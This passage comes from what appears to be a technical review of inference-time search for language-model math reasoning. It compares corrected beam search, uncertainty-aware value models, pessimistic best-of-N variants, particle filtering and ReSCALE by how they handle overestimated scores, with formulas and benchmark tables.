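| 3 billion, GSM8K | 81.7% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 54.4% |
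| 7 billion, GSM8K | 87.3% | 54.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 56.0% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 60.4% |

The correction raised the larger model's beam-search accuracy by 33.2 points on GSM8K, but most of that gain came from undoing the harm beam search had caused. Corrected beam search beat ordinary training with greedy decoding by 0.6 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on MATH-500. With a smaller training set of 2,800 difficult problems, corrected beam search scored 41.4% on MATH-500, below the 47.2% from ordinary training with greedy decoding.

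Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of uncorrected beam search to inflated Q-values. Total log-probability also favors short texts, because every added token lowers it, and this may explain part of the poor results. The correction adds no computation when the model answers questions, but a beam of five still processes about five times as many tokens as greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues do not compare the corrected beam search with a vote among five independent solutions.

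### Estimating the uncertainty of each score

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, tried to reduce the coverage losses that they had found in guided search. An ordinary value model turns a partial solution into a list of internal features, $x$, and multiplies them by learned weights, $b$. The new model adds a random part:

$$v = xb + x(W + W_0)\zeta.$$

$W_0$ contains random numbers that never change, $W$ contains learned weights, and $\zeta$ is a list of ten random numbers. In training, $\zeta$ selects one of ten components at a time, with a positive or negative sign, and every component has to predict the same outcome, which is possible only if $W$ cancels $W_0$. The model learns this cancellation for familiar kinds of text, so its predictions there hardly depend on $\zeta$. On unfamiliar text, the cancellation is incomplete and the predictions vary more,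 so their spread can be used to measure uncertainty.

This works like an ensemble of ten scorers that share everything except the last layer. The large network runs once on each partial solution, and each further prediction takes only a small multiplication. But if a wrong step has the same features as a correct one, all ten make the same mistake and the estimated uncertainty is low.

Group Thompson Sampling then selects the $b$ partial solutions to keep:

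1. The program draws one random $\zeta$ and scores all the candidates with it.
2. It keeps the candidate with the highest score.
3. It repeats this with new draws until it has $b$ different candidates. If the draws keep choosing candidates it already has, it picks one of the others at random.

Suppose one candidate has an average score of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has an average of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If their scores are drawn independently, the second candidate scores higher in 37% of draws, whereas ranking by average score would always put the first one ahead.

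The table shows coverage on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Complete solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary value model | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Uncertainty-aware search lowered coverage somewhat at one solution but removed most of the deficit at 16. When the search kept 16 partial solutions out of 256 candidates, its coverage was 5.5 points higher than with the ordinary value model. Repeated sampling is still far more efficient. Eight independent solutions take about as much text as one guided solution, and they covered 84.7% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for uncertainty-aware search.

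The gain may come from variety as much as from knowledge of the errors. Yu and colleagues also ranked candidates by their average score plus one standard deviation, which uses the same uncertainty estimates without random selection, and this did worse than the ordinary value model. Ranking by each candidate's probability of being the best did better, and random selection did better still. In the group's earlier work, nearly random selection had already kept more usable candidates, so a useful control would add random noise of the same average size to an ordinary value model. They also report that uncertainty estimates did not help on MATH, where the value model was too weak.

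Thompson sampling comes from problems in which trying an uncertain option reveals its true reward. In guided search, continuing an uncertain partial solution usually produces only more scores. Giving uncertain candidates extra chances therefore makes most sense when a proof checker or a set of tests will examine the finished solutions. A program that must return a single unchecked answer should instead lower uncertain scores, as in Smith and Winkler's correction. Qiao and colleagues take a similar approach with a PRM that uses Bayesian updates and conservative calibration for its scores. This improved both the predicted rewards and the results of larger searches on problems with images.

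Averaging several scorers can also reduce noise, though only the part they do not share. If $k$ scorers have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the standard deviation of the error by 23%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than 29%. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes a substitute for separately trained scorers that takes less compute. The method runs one PRM several times, switching off random parts of the network on each pass, and uses the average and spread of the results. A learned controller divides a fixed budget between rescoring old candidates and generating new ones. Systematic errors remain because all the passes use the same trained network. The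 method also adds a bonus for uncertainty.

### Limiting the influence of high scores

As an alternative to best-of-N, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose InferenceTimePessimism, which makes a random choice that favors high scores only up to a limit. It looks for the distribution with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for departing from the policy. The penalty is a constant, $\beta$, times the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the change in each response's relative probability. The solution is

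$$p(y) = \pi(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the score of response $y$ and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program generates N responses and sets $\lambda$ so that their average weight, the second factor in the formula, is 1. It then goes through the responses, accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts.

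Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.55, and the ideal probabilities are 87.5%, 12.5%, 0% and 0%. With $\beta = 0.3$, the cutoff falls to 0.27, and the probabilities become 53%, 28%, 19% and 0%.

A response's weight cannot exceed $(R_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. This limits the damage from a fault at the top of the ranking. In the earlier example of a scorer with a faulty top 1%, best-of-1,000 was correct only 10% of the time. A rule that chose uniformly at random from the top 10% would be correct 55% of the time, however many solutions the policy wrote.

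Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's typical (root-mean-square) error on the policy's ordinary responses, and let $C$ measure how far the best distribution is from the policy. For problems with right and wrong answers, $C$ is 1 divided by the share of correct responses. With a suitable $\beta$ and enough responses, the expected quality falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

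$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C}.$$

If a quarter of the responses are correct and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, this expression is 0.2. No method can guarantee a much smaller loss from the same information. The corresponding bound for best-of-N includes the term $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, which reaches 1 at 100 responses. On questions with right and wrong answers, best-of-N can come close to the optimal guarantee with a well-chosen $N$. The main advantage of InferenceTimePessimism on these questions is that, once $\beta$ is set, a developer can generate more responses without losing the guarantee.

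In the experiments, the language model Phi-3-Mini generated up to 8,192 responses to each question. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single response for four reward models, from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 3.3 ± 4.0 |
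| Gemma-RM | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 26.7 ± 4.0 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

InferenceTimePessimism helped most clearly with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N did worse than a single response. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The researchers also gave InferenceTimePessimism an advantage by choosing the best $\beta$ for each case while keeping N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Best-of-N might have done better with a smaller N.

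The strength of the limit matters, since a cautious rule wastes a good scorer. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it for each problem. Their program draws a response at random with weight

$$\left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\frac{\hat r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed setting, not a cutoff. At $\alpha = 2$, the weight grows linearly with the score. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight approaches $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, which favors the top scores much more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a response that scores 0.9 gets 1.7 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the linear weighting and 55 times under the exponential weighting.

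To choose $\alpha$, the program looks at the $K = \sqrt N$ highest scores and applies the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac1K \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}.$$

The scores $r_{(1)}, r_{(2)}, \dots$ are sorted from highest to lowest, and the maximum possible score is 1. $\kappa_0$ is the median of $\hat\kappa$ over many problems. Suppose the fifth-highest of 16 scores is 0.80. If the top four are 0.88, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.82, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.28. If they are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, $\hat\kappa$ rises to 1.84, and the program chooses more cautiously.

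This rule uses the distribution of scores, but the harm from a large N depends on the distribution of errors. Many scores near 1 may mean that the scorer is unreliable, or that the problem is easy and most solutions deserve high scores. The estimate is also noisy for small searches. With 50 responses, it uses only the top seven, and its standard error is about 38% of its value.

Hsu and colleagues compared the rules at equal numbers of responses, up to 1,024, using three language models and the same four reward models as Huang and colleagues. Best-of-N often lost accuracy at large N, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided best-of-N's decline. Its advantage varied, however. For example, it matched best-of-N in one case on multiple-choice questions and InferenceTimePessimism in one case on GSM8K.

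*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a well-chosen pessimistic rule beats best-of-N when quality is a linear function of normally distributed features.

### Keeping alternatives in the search

Guided search can apply similar limits after every step. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj et al., 2025) uses particle filtering, described earlier, with a PRM as the scorer. Each draw picks a partial solution with probability proportional to $e^w$, where $w$ is a weight based on the solution's score.

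The scale of these weights determines how cautious the method is. Suppose one of four partial solutions scores 0.9 and the others score 0.6. If the program applies a softmax to the raw scores, the first gets 31% of the draws, or 1.2 of the four places on average. If it converts the scores to log-odds before the softmax, the first gets 67%, or 2.7 places. Either way, the others keep some chance of surviving.

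Particle filtering with N particles generates about as much text as N independent solutions, if the program stores and reuses its work on shared beginnings. Puri and colleagues report that on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, particle filtering improved 4 to 16 times faster with added computation than deterministic search did. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, four particles exceeded GPT-4o's accuracy. The comparison with other searches on the same model is useful evidence about overestimation, but the comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence because the language models differ.

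Random selection reduces the influence of an overestimate but doesn't identify it. If the scorer is overconfident, candidates it overrates can still take most of the places early in the search. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* introduces entropic particle filtering to counter this. With a poorly calibrated PRM on AIME 2024, entropic particle filtering outperformed the standard method in searches with 2 to 32 particles.

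*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) presents maximin search, which keeps a set of partial solutions that score highly but differ from one another. It chooses the set that would still do well if the scores were wrong in plausible ways. The method needs no retraining, improved on ordinary PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average, and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

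*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) changes how Monte Carlo tree search divides its simulations. In the AlphaZero-style search of Feng and colleagues, a step with a few good early ratings gets more visits, and the program then tends to choose the most visited step. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that when a search gave a wrong answer, a few steps had received most of the visits, and that larger search budgets concentrated the visits further.

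Their replacement, ReSCALE, first adds random Gumbel noise to the log-probability of each possible step and keeps the $M$ highest results. This is equivalent to drawing $M$ different steps according to the policy's probabilities. Sequential halving then divides the simulations. With 8 steps and 24 simulations, for example, it works as follows:

1. Each of the 8 steps gets one simulation, and the program drops the worse half.
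2. Each of the remaining 4 gets two more, and the program again drops half.
3. Each of the last 2 gets four more, and the program chooses the better one.

The two finalists have seven simulations each, so neither is chosen just because the search visited it more. Each one's score adds its Gumbel noise and log-probability to its average value multiplied by at least 50. A difference of 0.1 in average value therefore changes the score by at least 5, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1.3. The value estimates mostly determine which step is chosen, after the noise has mostly affected which steps are considered.

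The table shows average accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In Game24, the task is to make 24 from four numbers.

| Test | Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

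ReSCALE kept improving where the older search declined. Both used the same language model and value network, so the selection method caused the difference. In a separate GSM8K test, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. But using roughly ten times as many tokens on GSM8K raised ReSCALE's accuracy by only 3.3 points. Best-of-32 reached 53.4% with 3,500 tokens, and the study does not report best-of-N results at the largest budget.

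### Unequal errors and equal compute

A method can avoid a decline in performance at large search budgets without correcting for candidates whose value estimates have larger errors. The table lists whether a method makes this correction separately from whether the researchers compared methods at equal compute.

| Method | Treatment of candidates with larger errors | Comparison at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
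| VerifierQ | Training lowers the values of unfamiliar text | Yes, on the same 256 solutions, apart from training |
| Supervised Optimism Correction | None directly | Only with other beam searches of the same width |
| Uncertainty-aware value model | Measures uncertainty, but gives uncertain candidates extra chances | With ordinary guided search, but not with repeated sampling |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Limits the weight of every high score | Yes, with the same maximum number of responses |
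| Best-of-Tails | Sets one level of caution for each problem | Yes, with the same number of responses |
| Particle filtering | None directly; random selection limits the damage | Approximately, by number of solutions |
| ReSCALE | None directly; surviving steps get equal numbers of simulations | Yes, by tokens, with AlphaZero-style search |

Comparing methods at equal numbers of responses or tokens leaves out the compute used for scoring, which is higher for methods that run the scorer after every step or several times per candidate. The comparisons for InferenceTimePessimism, Best-of-Tails and ReSCALE also omit majority voting, which needs no scorer and beat VerifierQ on MATH.
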